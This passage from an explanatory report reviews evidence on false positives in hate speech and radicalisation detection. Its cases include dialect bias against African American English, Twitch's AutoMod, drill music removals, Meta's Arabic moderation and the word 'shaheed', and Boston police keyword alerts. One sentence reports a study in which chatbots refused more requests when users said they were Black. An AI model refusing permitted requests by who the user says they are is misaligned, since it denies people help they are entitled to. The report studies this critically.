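Vague instructions, rather than culture, could explain much of the disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that received a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that received detailed guidelines.

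An earlier experiment also found that a short definition does little to make raters agree. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, and showing people Twitter's definition did not consistently raise it. CREHate and *Multi3Hate* gave raters a definition and some examples, and only half of the D3CODE raters received even a definition, so raters in all three studies had to decide much of the standard for themselves.

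Detailed guidelines may work across languages too. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.79 between raters from different language groups who had shared guidelines and cultural training. They judged 510 tweets in English translation, which would have removed some of the wording that causes trouble in the original languages. The result shows that people can learn a common standard, but they may not have shared one before the training.

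Agreement between raters depends on the posts as well as the instructions. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), raters using the same definition reached an alpha of 0.74 on French tweets, 0.65 on Greek ones and 0.54 on English ones.

Raters can also agree on a wrong label. If the guidelines list a reclaimed slur as hateful, careful raters will all mislabel posts by people who use it about themselves. Raters also keep some of their own biases, such as a tendency to rate African American English as more toxic, even when instructions warn against them. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that a better-designed task could remove from disagreement that is linked to people's identities and would remain. None of the cross-country studies repeated the task with detailed guidelines, so their results don't show how much of each kind they found.

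### One standard or several

Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide in advance what their labels are for. A platform enforcing a policy needs raters who all apply that policy, and outsiders can then read the guidelines and object to them. A researcher studying public opinion should encourage differing answers and keep all of them. Röttger and colleagues criticise the common compromise of giving vague instructions and then reducing the answers to one label, because this neither enforces a rule nor records what people think.

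Labelling each post by majority vote discards a lot of information. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a hate speech dataset in which raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts divided raters only over whether they were hateful or merely offensive, which is a difference of degree. A majority vote turns that difference into a firm yes or no, and a model trained on the resulting labels gets no information about how close the vote was.

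One alternative is to predict how many people would object to a post. Ross and colleagues found that individuals agreed poorly, but the share of people who called each tweet hateful was very similar in the groups with and without a definition (a correlation of 0.895). They suggest predicting a degree of hatefulness. Riabi and colleagues similarly trained a model to predict call for action as a number. In French it was worse at predicting the exact level, with a macro-F1 of 53.2 instead of 65.7, but its errors were nearly always of only one level. That could suit a tool that ranks posts for human readers, where a one-level error does little harm. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys more elaborate models that predict the views of different raters separately.

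Someone still has to decide whose views count. Nationality is a crude guide because people within a country differ so much, and other traits are not obviously better. In a dataset on offensiveness, *Who and What?* (2026) found no lasting effect of any rater characteristic by itself, although hateful words swayed older raters more than younger ones. A detector that learned each country's majority opinion could also leave a minority unprotected wherever most people see nothing wrong with insulting it. Davani and colleagues warn against using their results to set platform policies, and say that if a group finds more or less content offensive, that does not mean moderation should differ for that group.

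One written standard is easier to justify for decisions that can lead to punishment or surveillance, because people need to know which rule they have broken. Local raters are still needed to establish what a post means. Iranians can explain that protesters use "death to Khamenei" to mean "down with Khamenei", but whether wanting a leader gone counts as radical depends on the definition. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each post. This would help show whether two raters who disagreed had read the words differently or had applied different rules to the same reading.

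## False alarms on dialect and subcultural speech

A classifier picks up the standards of the people who labelled its training data, along with their misunderstandings. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that 48% of the raters for one widely used collection of English tweets lived in Venezuela. The collection's creators did not consider whether this affected the labels, or whether the raters knew English well enough.

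Researchers test for these false alarms by running a classifier on text from different communities and comparing how often it flags each group's writing. Nearly all of these audits concern offensiveness, toxicity or hate speech, so their findings apply to radicalisation detectors only where those rely on the same words.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among African Americans but not limited to them. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Google's Perspective service scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

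Sap and colleagues studied two collections of labelled tweets, the set of about 25,000 that Davidson and others gathered in 2017 using the Hatebase word list and the set of about 100,000 with the Venezuelan raters. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognise words typical of areas with many Black or many white residents. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier gave a tweet a label that the raters had not given it.

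| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 25,000 tweets | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 tweets | None (normal) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 46.3% only approximates the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged. The tweets that raters had not called offensive apparently include those they had called hate speech, so some of the errors were hateful tweets that the classifier labelled merely offensive. The bias may also have been worse than the table shows. If raters had wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, a classifier that made the same mistake would be counted as correct.

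The classifiers were also more likely to label white-aligned tweets as normal when raters had put them in another category. The classifier trained on the larger collection did this with 30.5% of such white-aligned tweets, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets. Part of that difference may be harmless, because the other categories included spam.

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets, using counts of words and short phrases. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset had the largest gap between the two groups. It labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's, and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 1.9%.

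Choosing more knowledgeable raters did not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets, and the classifier trained on it still flagged 2.3% of the black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of the white-aligned ones.

These percentages are not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which of the tweets were harmful. One group might have written more offensive tweets. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. The gap in hate speech labels reversed for tweets with the spelling of the n-word that African Americans often use in a friendly way. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets with that spelling hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing *bitch*, however, the classifier trained on the Venezuelan raters'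 collection labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

The two words alone cannot explain the gap. They occurred in 2.25% and 1.7% of the black-aligned tweets and in 0.15% and 0.5% of the white-aligned ones. Even if the classifier trained on the 2017 data had flagged every tweet containing either word, they would account for only about a quarter of its 14-point gap in hateful and offensive labels combined. Other swear words could account for more of it.

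The comparison may also be circular. The program that estimates dialect relies on word frequencies, so a word such as the n-word can make a tweet more likely both to count as AAE and to be flagged. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by also using tweets from people who had reported their own race, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. The classifier trained on the 2017 data rated the African Americans' tweets 20.0% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 13.5% for the white participants' tweets. For tweets grouped by inferred dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%.

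The gap shrank from about 2.1 times to 1.5 times. Circularity may explain some of the reduction. Another likely reason is that many African Americans don't write in AAE, or don't use it in every tweet, so self-reported race is a weaker guide to dialect.

*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) sorted the tweets in the Venezuelan raters' collection by topic and found two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with AAE. This is a clue to where the association comes from, since a classifier trained on the collection could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

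### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would judge AAE tweets differently when prompted to consider dialect or race. Separate groups of online workers judged 1,351 tweets from the two collections, with five people in each group rating each tweet. One group saw only the tweets. A second also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. A third group's instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race directly. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

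| What the raters were told | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly affected whether they were offended themselves.

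The experiment shows that raters label the same words differently when they know more about the writer, but it doesn't establish which labels are right. About three-quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, they might also have excused tweets that AAE speakers would find offensive. Asking AAE speakers to judge the same tweets would have tested this.

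Raters' attitudes matter as well as their knowledge. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 follow-up in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on these people's ratings would learn to wrongly flag AAE and to miss abuse aimed at Black people.

### Swear words or grammar?

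If swear words cause most of the false alarms, a developer could reduce them by giving those words less weight, but false alarms caused by AAE grammar would be harder to fix. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate these two causes. They trained newer classifiers, based on the language model BERT, on the same two collections that Sap and colleagues had used, then ran the classifiers on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE.

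A program replaced the swear words in about 6,000 profane tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as *butt* for *ass*. The table shows the labels before and after.

| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Hate speech (2017 collection) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Abusive (larger collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
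| Hate speech (larger collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The 2017 collection's category of offensive language covers any text with profanity, harmful or not, so most of the labels behind the 96.2% figure were correct by that definition. The last row is better evidence of bias. A swear word alone does not make a tweet hate speech, yet changing the swear words removed about four-fifths of the hate speech labels.

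One of the tweets came from a wrestling fan who wanted one wrestler to "beat the hell out of" another. The first classifier labelled it offensive and the second labelled it hate speech. When the program masked the word *hell*, both labelled it normal, although the tweet still described violence.

The experiment probably understates the effect of swearing. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning. The remaining swear words could partly explain why the classifiers still flagged the reworded tweets much more often than AAE tweets in general, though people may also swear more in tweets that would be hostile even without the swearing.

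Word counters also miss relevant words in AAE. Harris and colleagues first looked for swear words using LIWC, a word-counting program, but its list lacked many that are common in AAE and included many that are rare in it. They had to add a large number from the tweets. If a researcher used the unmodified list to compare anger or swearing between dialects, the results would partly reflect which words the list covers.

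To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues selected tweets with four kinds of AAE construction, including double negatives and *be* for habitual actions ("he be working out"). The share labelled offensive ranged from 25.4% to 28.7%, compared with 28.5% for all the AAE tweets. They conclude that these constructions had little effect.

This conclusion is less secure than the one about swearing. All 50,000 tweets were in AAE, so a classifier that penalised every AAE construction equally would have given the same result. The list for one category includes *wanna* and *gonna*, which are common in most informal English. Only 138 tweets contained a construction in the smallest category. A direct test would be to rewrite each tweet in standard grammar, leave the other words unchanged and compare the scores. Harris and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison.

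More recent work on language models finds an effect of grammar, though on a different task. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When a passage was in AAE, the models were still more likely to continue it in standard American English. Grammar was the strongest trigger, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". These results don't contradict those of Harris and colleagues, because a model can treat a construction as a mistake without classifying it as abuse.

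Newer models also don't always treat dialect as a warning sign. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two chatbots refused almost no requests with instructions in AAE or Singaporean English, but refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. The closest evidence on detection is Wang and Song's test, described earlier, in which one current model's false alarms about Black people came mostly from reclaimed slurs. None of these three studies measures how often current models flag ordinary posts in AAE, so the rates from 2019 and 2022 may not apply to the systems platforms use now.

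### Offensive language and threats

Many platforms and researchers use classifiers smaller than these language models because they need little computing power. *How AI Fails*, a 2025 audit by Ghimire, tested one of the best known, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The model scores each tweet from 0 to 1 on six kinds of toxicity. The table shows the average scores for four of them.

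| Score | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Ghimire reports that AAE tweets scored 1.8 times higher on average for toxicity (the table gives nearly 1.9) and 8.8 times higher for identity hate. The second ratio is large partly because both averages are small. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of tweets with very high scores pulled up the average. A moderation threshold would catch those same tweets, and the model flagged AAE more often at every useful threshold.

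A program had again inferred the dialect, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though some probably were not. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence about the model's scores, but weaker evidence about its false positive rate.

The threat scores, which matter most for finding violent extremists, were close to zero for both dialects. This suggests that the model's bias mainly concerns vulgarity and identity, not violence. Similarly, in the 2017 tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but −0.06 with "hate speech". A doubled rate of offensive labels therefore does not prove that a radicalisation detector would flag twice as many AAE speakers.

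A detector can still pick up the bias if it treats swearing, anger or general toxicity as a warning sign, as many of the systems described earlier do. It may also have religious biases. In an example from Ghimire, toxic-bert gave a score of 0.68 to a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a "Muslim guy". With a threshold of 0.70, the model would flag only the second. One pair of sentences cannot show how common this is, but the effect could be serious in a search for Islamist extremism.

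### Drag queens and other LGBTQ speakers

Drag queens often trade mock insults, which software can mistake for real ones. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored higher than white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that conventionally offensive words sometimes had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech, which Perspective had not detected.

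The study found that the two groups' scores overlapped, not that drag queens scored higher as a group. Its average scores for whole accounts are also not false positive rates, because some of the drag queens' tweets may have been abusive by anyone's standard.

The white nationalists' scores are also misleading, because people can advocate racial separation in polite language. Similarly, members of Stormfront wrote more positively on average than users of Reddit's news section. A system that ranked accounts by toxicity would send an investigator to some of the drag queens before some of the white nationalists. Both the false alarms and the misses come from treating rudeness as a sign of ideology, and changing the threshold would not correct the ranking.

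False alarms also affect people who are not performers. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Dorn's finding that tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be wrongly classified as toxic. The less common a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. The researchers think the algorithms misread language common in queer communities. That is plausible, but small groups may also talk more about discrimination, and mentioning hostile words or identities such as *gay* can raise a tweet's score even if it contains no in-group language.

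### Twitch's AutoMod

The studies so far tested research classifiers or a scoring service, not the decisions of a working moderation system. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. They created private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets through them, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs on their strictest setting. The table shows how often it blocked hateful and harmless comments.

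| Dataset | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, comments from real users | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, generated by a language model | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real posts | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

The false positive rate was 16% overall but ranged from 2% to 41% across datasets. It was low on the two datasets of implicit hate, but AutoMod also missed at least 93% of the hateful comments there. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless comments equally often, so a block was no evidence that a comment was hateful. DynaHate is deliberately difficult, so its false positive rate would not apply to ordinary chat. The 9% rate on SBIC is probably too high, because the "harmless" group included comments that some raters had found offensive. Shukla and colleagues counted a comment as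 hateful only if it had the maximum offensiveness score.

Swear words and slurs seem to drive many of AutoMod's decisions. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate comments it blocked contained profanity, while 89.8% of the hateful comments it missed contained none. After group names were replaced with slurs for the same groups in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had allowed, it blocked all of them.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words used to empower or as terms of endearment when the intention is clear. To test whether AutoMod, Twitch's automated moderation tool, applies this exception, researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions and had a language model write harmless sentences containing them, including educational and empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences on a moderate setting and 98.5% on the strictest.

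That result is compatible with a low overall false positive rate, because most harmless messages contain no such words. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmless messages that contain a sensitive word and 2% of other harmless messages. In a channel where one harmless message in 1,000 contains a sensitive word, it would block about 2.1% of harmless messages. In a channel where one in ten does, such as one run by people who use a reclaimed term for themselves, it would block 10.8%. The average over the whole platform would be close to the first channel's rate, because most channels are like the first.

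Streamers can allow particular words in their own channels, which gives them more control than most platforms offer. But Shukla and colleagues point out that allowing a word would also let hostile visitors use it as an insult. The audit covers only English, and Twitch may have changed AutoMod since the tests in December 2024 and January 2025.

### Banter and teasing

The audit provides little evidence about how video game players on Twitch talk to each other, because its comments came from hate speech datasets, not game chat, and AutoMod received them one at a time. Shukla and colleagues ran a small test of whether surrounding messages affected AutoMod's decisions. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that it ignores conversational context. However, the harmless comments were not replies to the hateful ones, so even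 a system that used context would probably have made the same decisions.

There is little measured evidence on gaming banter and friendly teasing, and none of these audits gives a false positive rate for either. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems in the original HateCheck study handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, but got only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs right. Systems may therefore be able to handle friendly swearing when their training data contains plenty of it. Results for profanity are a poor substitute for data on banter and teasing, however, because teasing targets a person, as bullying does, and often uses the same insult.

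A useful study would collect whole conversations and ask the people who received the messages whether they had felt teased or attacked. Outside raters could not judge this reliably, because it depends on the relationship between sender and recipient. Recipients' answers would also need careful interpretation, since people who are being bullied sometimes laugh along. Without such a study, a school cannot reliably estimate how many of a bullying detector's alerts would be about teasing between friends.

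### Grief and threats in Chicago

Most of the flagged speech discussed so far has been harmless, but research on gang-involved young people in Chicago shows the danger of simply ignoring a community's violent or insulting language. Since the mid-2010s, Desmond Patton, a professor of social work, and colleagues have studied tweets by a 17-year-old gang member, who was shot dead in 2014, and by the people she talked to online. They sorted the tweets into expressions of loss, aggression and everything else, to help outreach workers prevent violence.

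In a 2018 study, the team found that aggressive tweets tended to follow expressions of grief within about two days. Expressions of grief were therefore useful as early warnings, although they were not themselves threats. An outreach worker who saw a post about a dead friend might have time to offer support before anyone talked about revenge. A sentiment model that scored both kinds of post as strongly negative would not distinguish grief from aggression, and a police force that treated them as the same could investigate people for mourning.

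Outsiders find the distinction hard too. Patton and colleagues compared how graduate students and people with local knowledge labelled 1,851 tweets containing images. The disagreements between the two groups convinced the team that local expertise was necessary. In one case the team has described, what looked like a threat was a line from a rap song. Someone who knows the names of rival groups and of people who have died can also recognise a taunt that an outsider would miss, so the local readers were not simply more lenient.

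The research supports using local knowledge, but it covers one city and one social network, so the two-day pattern may not hold elsewhere. It is also not directly about extremism, and although gang feuds and extremist movements can both produce threats, a gang does not need a political programme.

### Drill lyrics

The quotation from a rap song relates to a larger dispute about drill, a style of rap that began in Chicago and developed its own form in London. Drill lyrics often describe shootings and stabbings and sometimes mock rivals. Police in London argue that some tracks provoke retaliation. Many musicians and researchers reply that violent lyrics are a convention of the genre and that the police treat fictional lyrics as confessions.

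In 2022, the Oversight Board ruled on Meta's removal of a short clip of a drill track from Instagram. London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review the track because of a possible link to gang violence. Meta's specialists decided that a reference to a 2017 shooting made it a "veiled threat". They removed the clip and 52 other posts containing the track, and Meta's automated systems later removed it another 112 times.

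The Board overturned the decision because it found too little evidence of a credible threat, and it criticised Meta for giving too little weight to the artistic nature of the track. People made the original misjudgement, relying on information from the police that no word list contained. Automated systems then repeated it without assessing each post afresh. Someone who shared the clip to criticise the lyrics could have lost their post in the same way.

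The Board also obtained figures from the Metropolitan Police showing that the force asked social media and streaming companies to review or remove drill music 286 times in the year to May 2022. Of those requests, 255 led to removals. The companies usually agreed with the police, but the 89% removal rate doesn't measure how many of the tracks were dangerous. Estimating the false positive rate would require the number of harmless tracks and the number of those that the police reported.

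In 2020, Kleinberg and McFarlane tested part of the police argument by applying sentiment analysis to drill lyrics. They found that the lyrics had not become more negative over time and, if anything, had become more positive. They also found no meaningful relationship between drill and three kinds of violent crime recorded by London police. These findings are evidence against treating the genre as a cause of violence across the city. They do not settle whether a track that names a victim could lead to an attack, because one attack would barely change London's crime figures and a taunt can have a positive tone.

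## Word lists and classifiers in use by platforms, police and schools

Organisations that run detection systems rarely publish how often they are wrong, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who obtained internal records, such as consultants, journalists and civil liberties groups. For example, the number of drill tracks London's police reported is public only because the Oversight Board asked for the figures. The evidence on Meta's terrorism rules, the Boston police's keywords and British school software concerns radicalisation, but American schools mostly look for signs of self-harm, bullying and violence.

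### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech while leaving up antisemitic posts and incitement. At the Oversight Board's request, Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR interviewed staff and users, and examined internal data and individual cases.

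BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and more often left up Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

BSR's comparison is good evidence that Arabic speakers had more posts wrongly removed per person, but it doesn't show how much less accurate the software was in Arabic. Wrongful removals per user depend on how much people post as well as on the false positive rate. If a system wrongly removed 1% of harmless posts in each language, and Arabic speakers wrote 30 harmless posts each about the conflict while Hebrew speakers wrote ten, Arabic speakers would lose three times as many posts per person. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each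 language broke the rules.

BSR thought the software was probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifier learned from the decisions of human reviewers who may not have understood it, because Meta may not have matched posts to reviewers by dialect. Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to know both the language and the local context. BSR presented these as possible causes for Meta to investigate, and published no error rate for any dialect.

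One failure clearly came from a word list. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The block hid the hashtag from search results while Instagram and Facebook users were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May.

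Other removals followed from Meta's rules. Meta bases its list of dangerous organisations partly on American terrorism designations, which disproportionately concern groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on the list and also governed Gaza, but the rules made no exception for praising it as a government. A post that thanked a Hamas-run ministry for mending a road could therefore break the rules, and a classifier that applied them perfectly would have removed it. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it did find several cases where seemingly neutral policies and practices affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more than others.

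Each removal could also bring a "strike" that restricted the account. Meta cancelled a wrongful strike after a successful appeal but left it in place if the user never appealed. Counting successful appeals would therefore understate the number of errors, especially among people who didn't expect an appeal to work.

### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier by September 2022. The company also stopped contractors from adding keywords to its blocklist without approval from its own specialists, and it reports knowing of no comparable blocklist error since (Meta, 2023).

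Meta took longer to start sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. The work was still in progress in September 2024 (Meta, 2024), and the system launched two months later. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It expects the dialect system to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. Meta could have measured the effect by sending some posts to reviewers who knew the dialect and similar posts to reviewers chosen the old way, then having Palestinian experts check both sets of decisions.

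Meta abandoned a plan to track hate speech by target, citing limited resources. It therefore still cannot tell whether antisemitic or anti-Arab posts become more common during a crisis.

Complaints continued after Meta introduced the Hebrew classifier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* describes internal documents that contain no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta replies that Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors check its accuracy in other ways. In ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society organisations told Meta that it was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. They wrote in October 2024, just before the dialect system launched, so their letter can't show whether the system helped.

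Meta can also create false alarms without changing a classifier, by lowering the threshold at which its software removes posts automatically. It did this after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. According to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024), the Oversight Board found that the change led to the removal of posts that Meta should have allowed. Outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile without figures for both the posts wrongly removed and the harmful posts missed.

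### The Arabic word "shaheed"

Even reviewers who understand every dialect will remove harmless posts if a rule requires it. Until 2024, Meta removed any post it found that applied the Arabic word *shaheed* to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, without its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

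Meta treated *shaheed* as praise because people usually translate it as "martyr". But Arabic speakers also use it for soldiers, victims of natural disasters and civilians killed in terrorist attacks, and in some communities it is a first name or surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, *shuhada*, for the people murdered at two mosques in Christchurch. Many other languages have borrowed the word, so the rule affected posts in those languages too.

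The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives examples of what the rule covered. Meta could remove a complaint about the condition of a local road if the road's name included *shaheed* and the name of a listed person. It could also remove a human rights campaigner's post condemning a government for executing a listed person without trial. Meta acknowledged that it was removing posts that did not praise anyone, particularly posts by Arabic speakers. It had begun reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement.

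The Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word *shaheed* that were made after the October 2023 attack. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning any listed person or organisation. A word list that treated *shaheed* alone as a sign of support for terrorism would therefore have been wrong about almost all of these posts.

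The study provides much less evidence about the precision of Meta's actual rule, which applied only when the word referred to a listed person. Few of the posts used it that way. The researchers could also see only posts that Meta had left up, so the sample excluded those removed under the rule, including any that did praise terrorists.

The Board recommended allowing the word unless the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about wanting to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that was on Meta's list. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would apply.

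A minority of the Board disagreed. Some pointed out that terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. CyberWell's *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* likewise objects that a looser rule would let prohibited content stay online. The Board found no research showing that use of the word causes violence, though it accepted that some attackers wanted to become martyrs. The lack of data weakens both sides' arguments, because nobody outside Meta could count the harmless posts the rule removed either.

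Meta originally proposed six signals of violence, including any reference to military language. Its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) describes testing the Board's shorter list of three signals on real posts from several markets. Meta concluded that these three captured the most harmful content without restricting too much speech, and accepted them in July 2024. It did not publish the test results and declined to release its classifiers' accuracy by language. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, also criticises Meta for refusing to disclose which terms it bans completely.

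The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) contains the only published measure of the effect. The Board's data team counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views, and found 19.5% more per day between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The team collected 31,498 posts in all, which implies that the daily number rose from about 72 to about 86.

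The rule change may explain some of that rise, but Israel also killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, and either death would have prompted many posts about martyrs. The figure also counts popular posts of every kind, so it can't show whether the extra posts reported news, expressed grief or praised attacks.

### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

Failing to remove incitement can do far more harm than removing a complaint about a road. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, argues that Meta's inaction in Myanmar and Ethiopia "contributed to the supercharging of violence". Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017. The following year, after an earlier review by BSR, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its site to incite violence there. 7amleh's claim about Ethiopia refers to the war that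 began in the northern region of Tigray in 2020.

These cases are evidence of a serious failure, but they do not show how well any word list or classifier worked, because "inaction" could mean that Meta had no suitable software, employed too few people who knew the languages or ignored user reports. A low number of wrongful removals would not be a sign of quality either, since a word list that matches nothing, like the Hindi one, causes no wrongful removals.

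### Boston's "Islamic Extremist Terminology"

Police can use keywords to find posts as well as remove them. Between 2014 and 2016, Boston's police department used Geofeedia, a program that searched social media posts by location and emailed an alert when one contained a chosen term. Eledroos and Crockford (2018), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, examined about 1,900 of these alerts, obtained through a public records request.

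About 67% of the alerts, or nearly 1,300, were in a category the police called "Islamic Extremist Terminology". It included *ISIS*, but also the ordinary religious words *ummah* (community), *jannah* (paradise) and *tawheed* (the oneness of God). An invitation to Muslims to join a charity walk against hunger triggered an alert because it contained *ummah*. The police also tracked #muslimlivesmatter after a gunman killed three Muslim students in North Carolina.

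Eledroos and Crockford found no post that appeared to link its writer to terrorism or other violence. The posts that mentioned *ISIS* were jokes or comments on the news. If their reading is right, the list's precision for terrorism was zero over a period in which the police received roughly four alerts a day. Analysts could read that many, so volume was not the problem. Terrorists are so rare in any city that even a much better list might have found none.

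The police disputed the ACLU's conclusions. In Fox News' *Social media surveillance unfairly targeted Muslims, report says*, police spokesman Michael McCarthy says that analysts checked the alerts and discarded data unrelated to public safety. He adds that the police chose keywords in response to events, and were worried about demonstrations and a backlash against Muslims after the North Carolina murders.

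That is a reasonable explanation for following #muslimlivesmatter, because a post about a demonstration would then be a correct match, but it doesn't explain why the police classified *ummah* as extremist. McCarthy also gave no example of a terrorist threat that the alerts had uncovered. The closest thing to a success came from a different category, posts by young people who rode dirt bikes around the city. Eledroos and Crockford think these posts may have helped the police arrest some people for reckless driving.

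Boston's police chose their terms and categories with the help of samples from Geofeedia, which sold its software to police forces across the country. The records don't show that anyone first checked how Muslims in Boston used the words. They also don't show whether the police investigated any of the people flagged or passed their details to other agencies, so the harm to those people is unknown.

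### Radicalisation keywords in British schools

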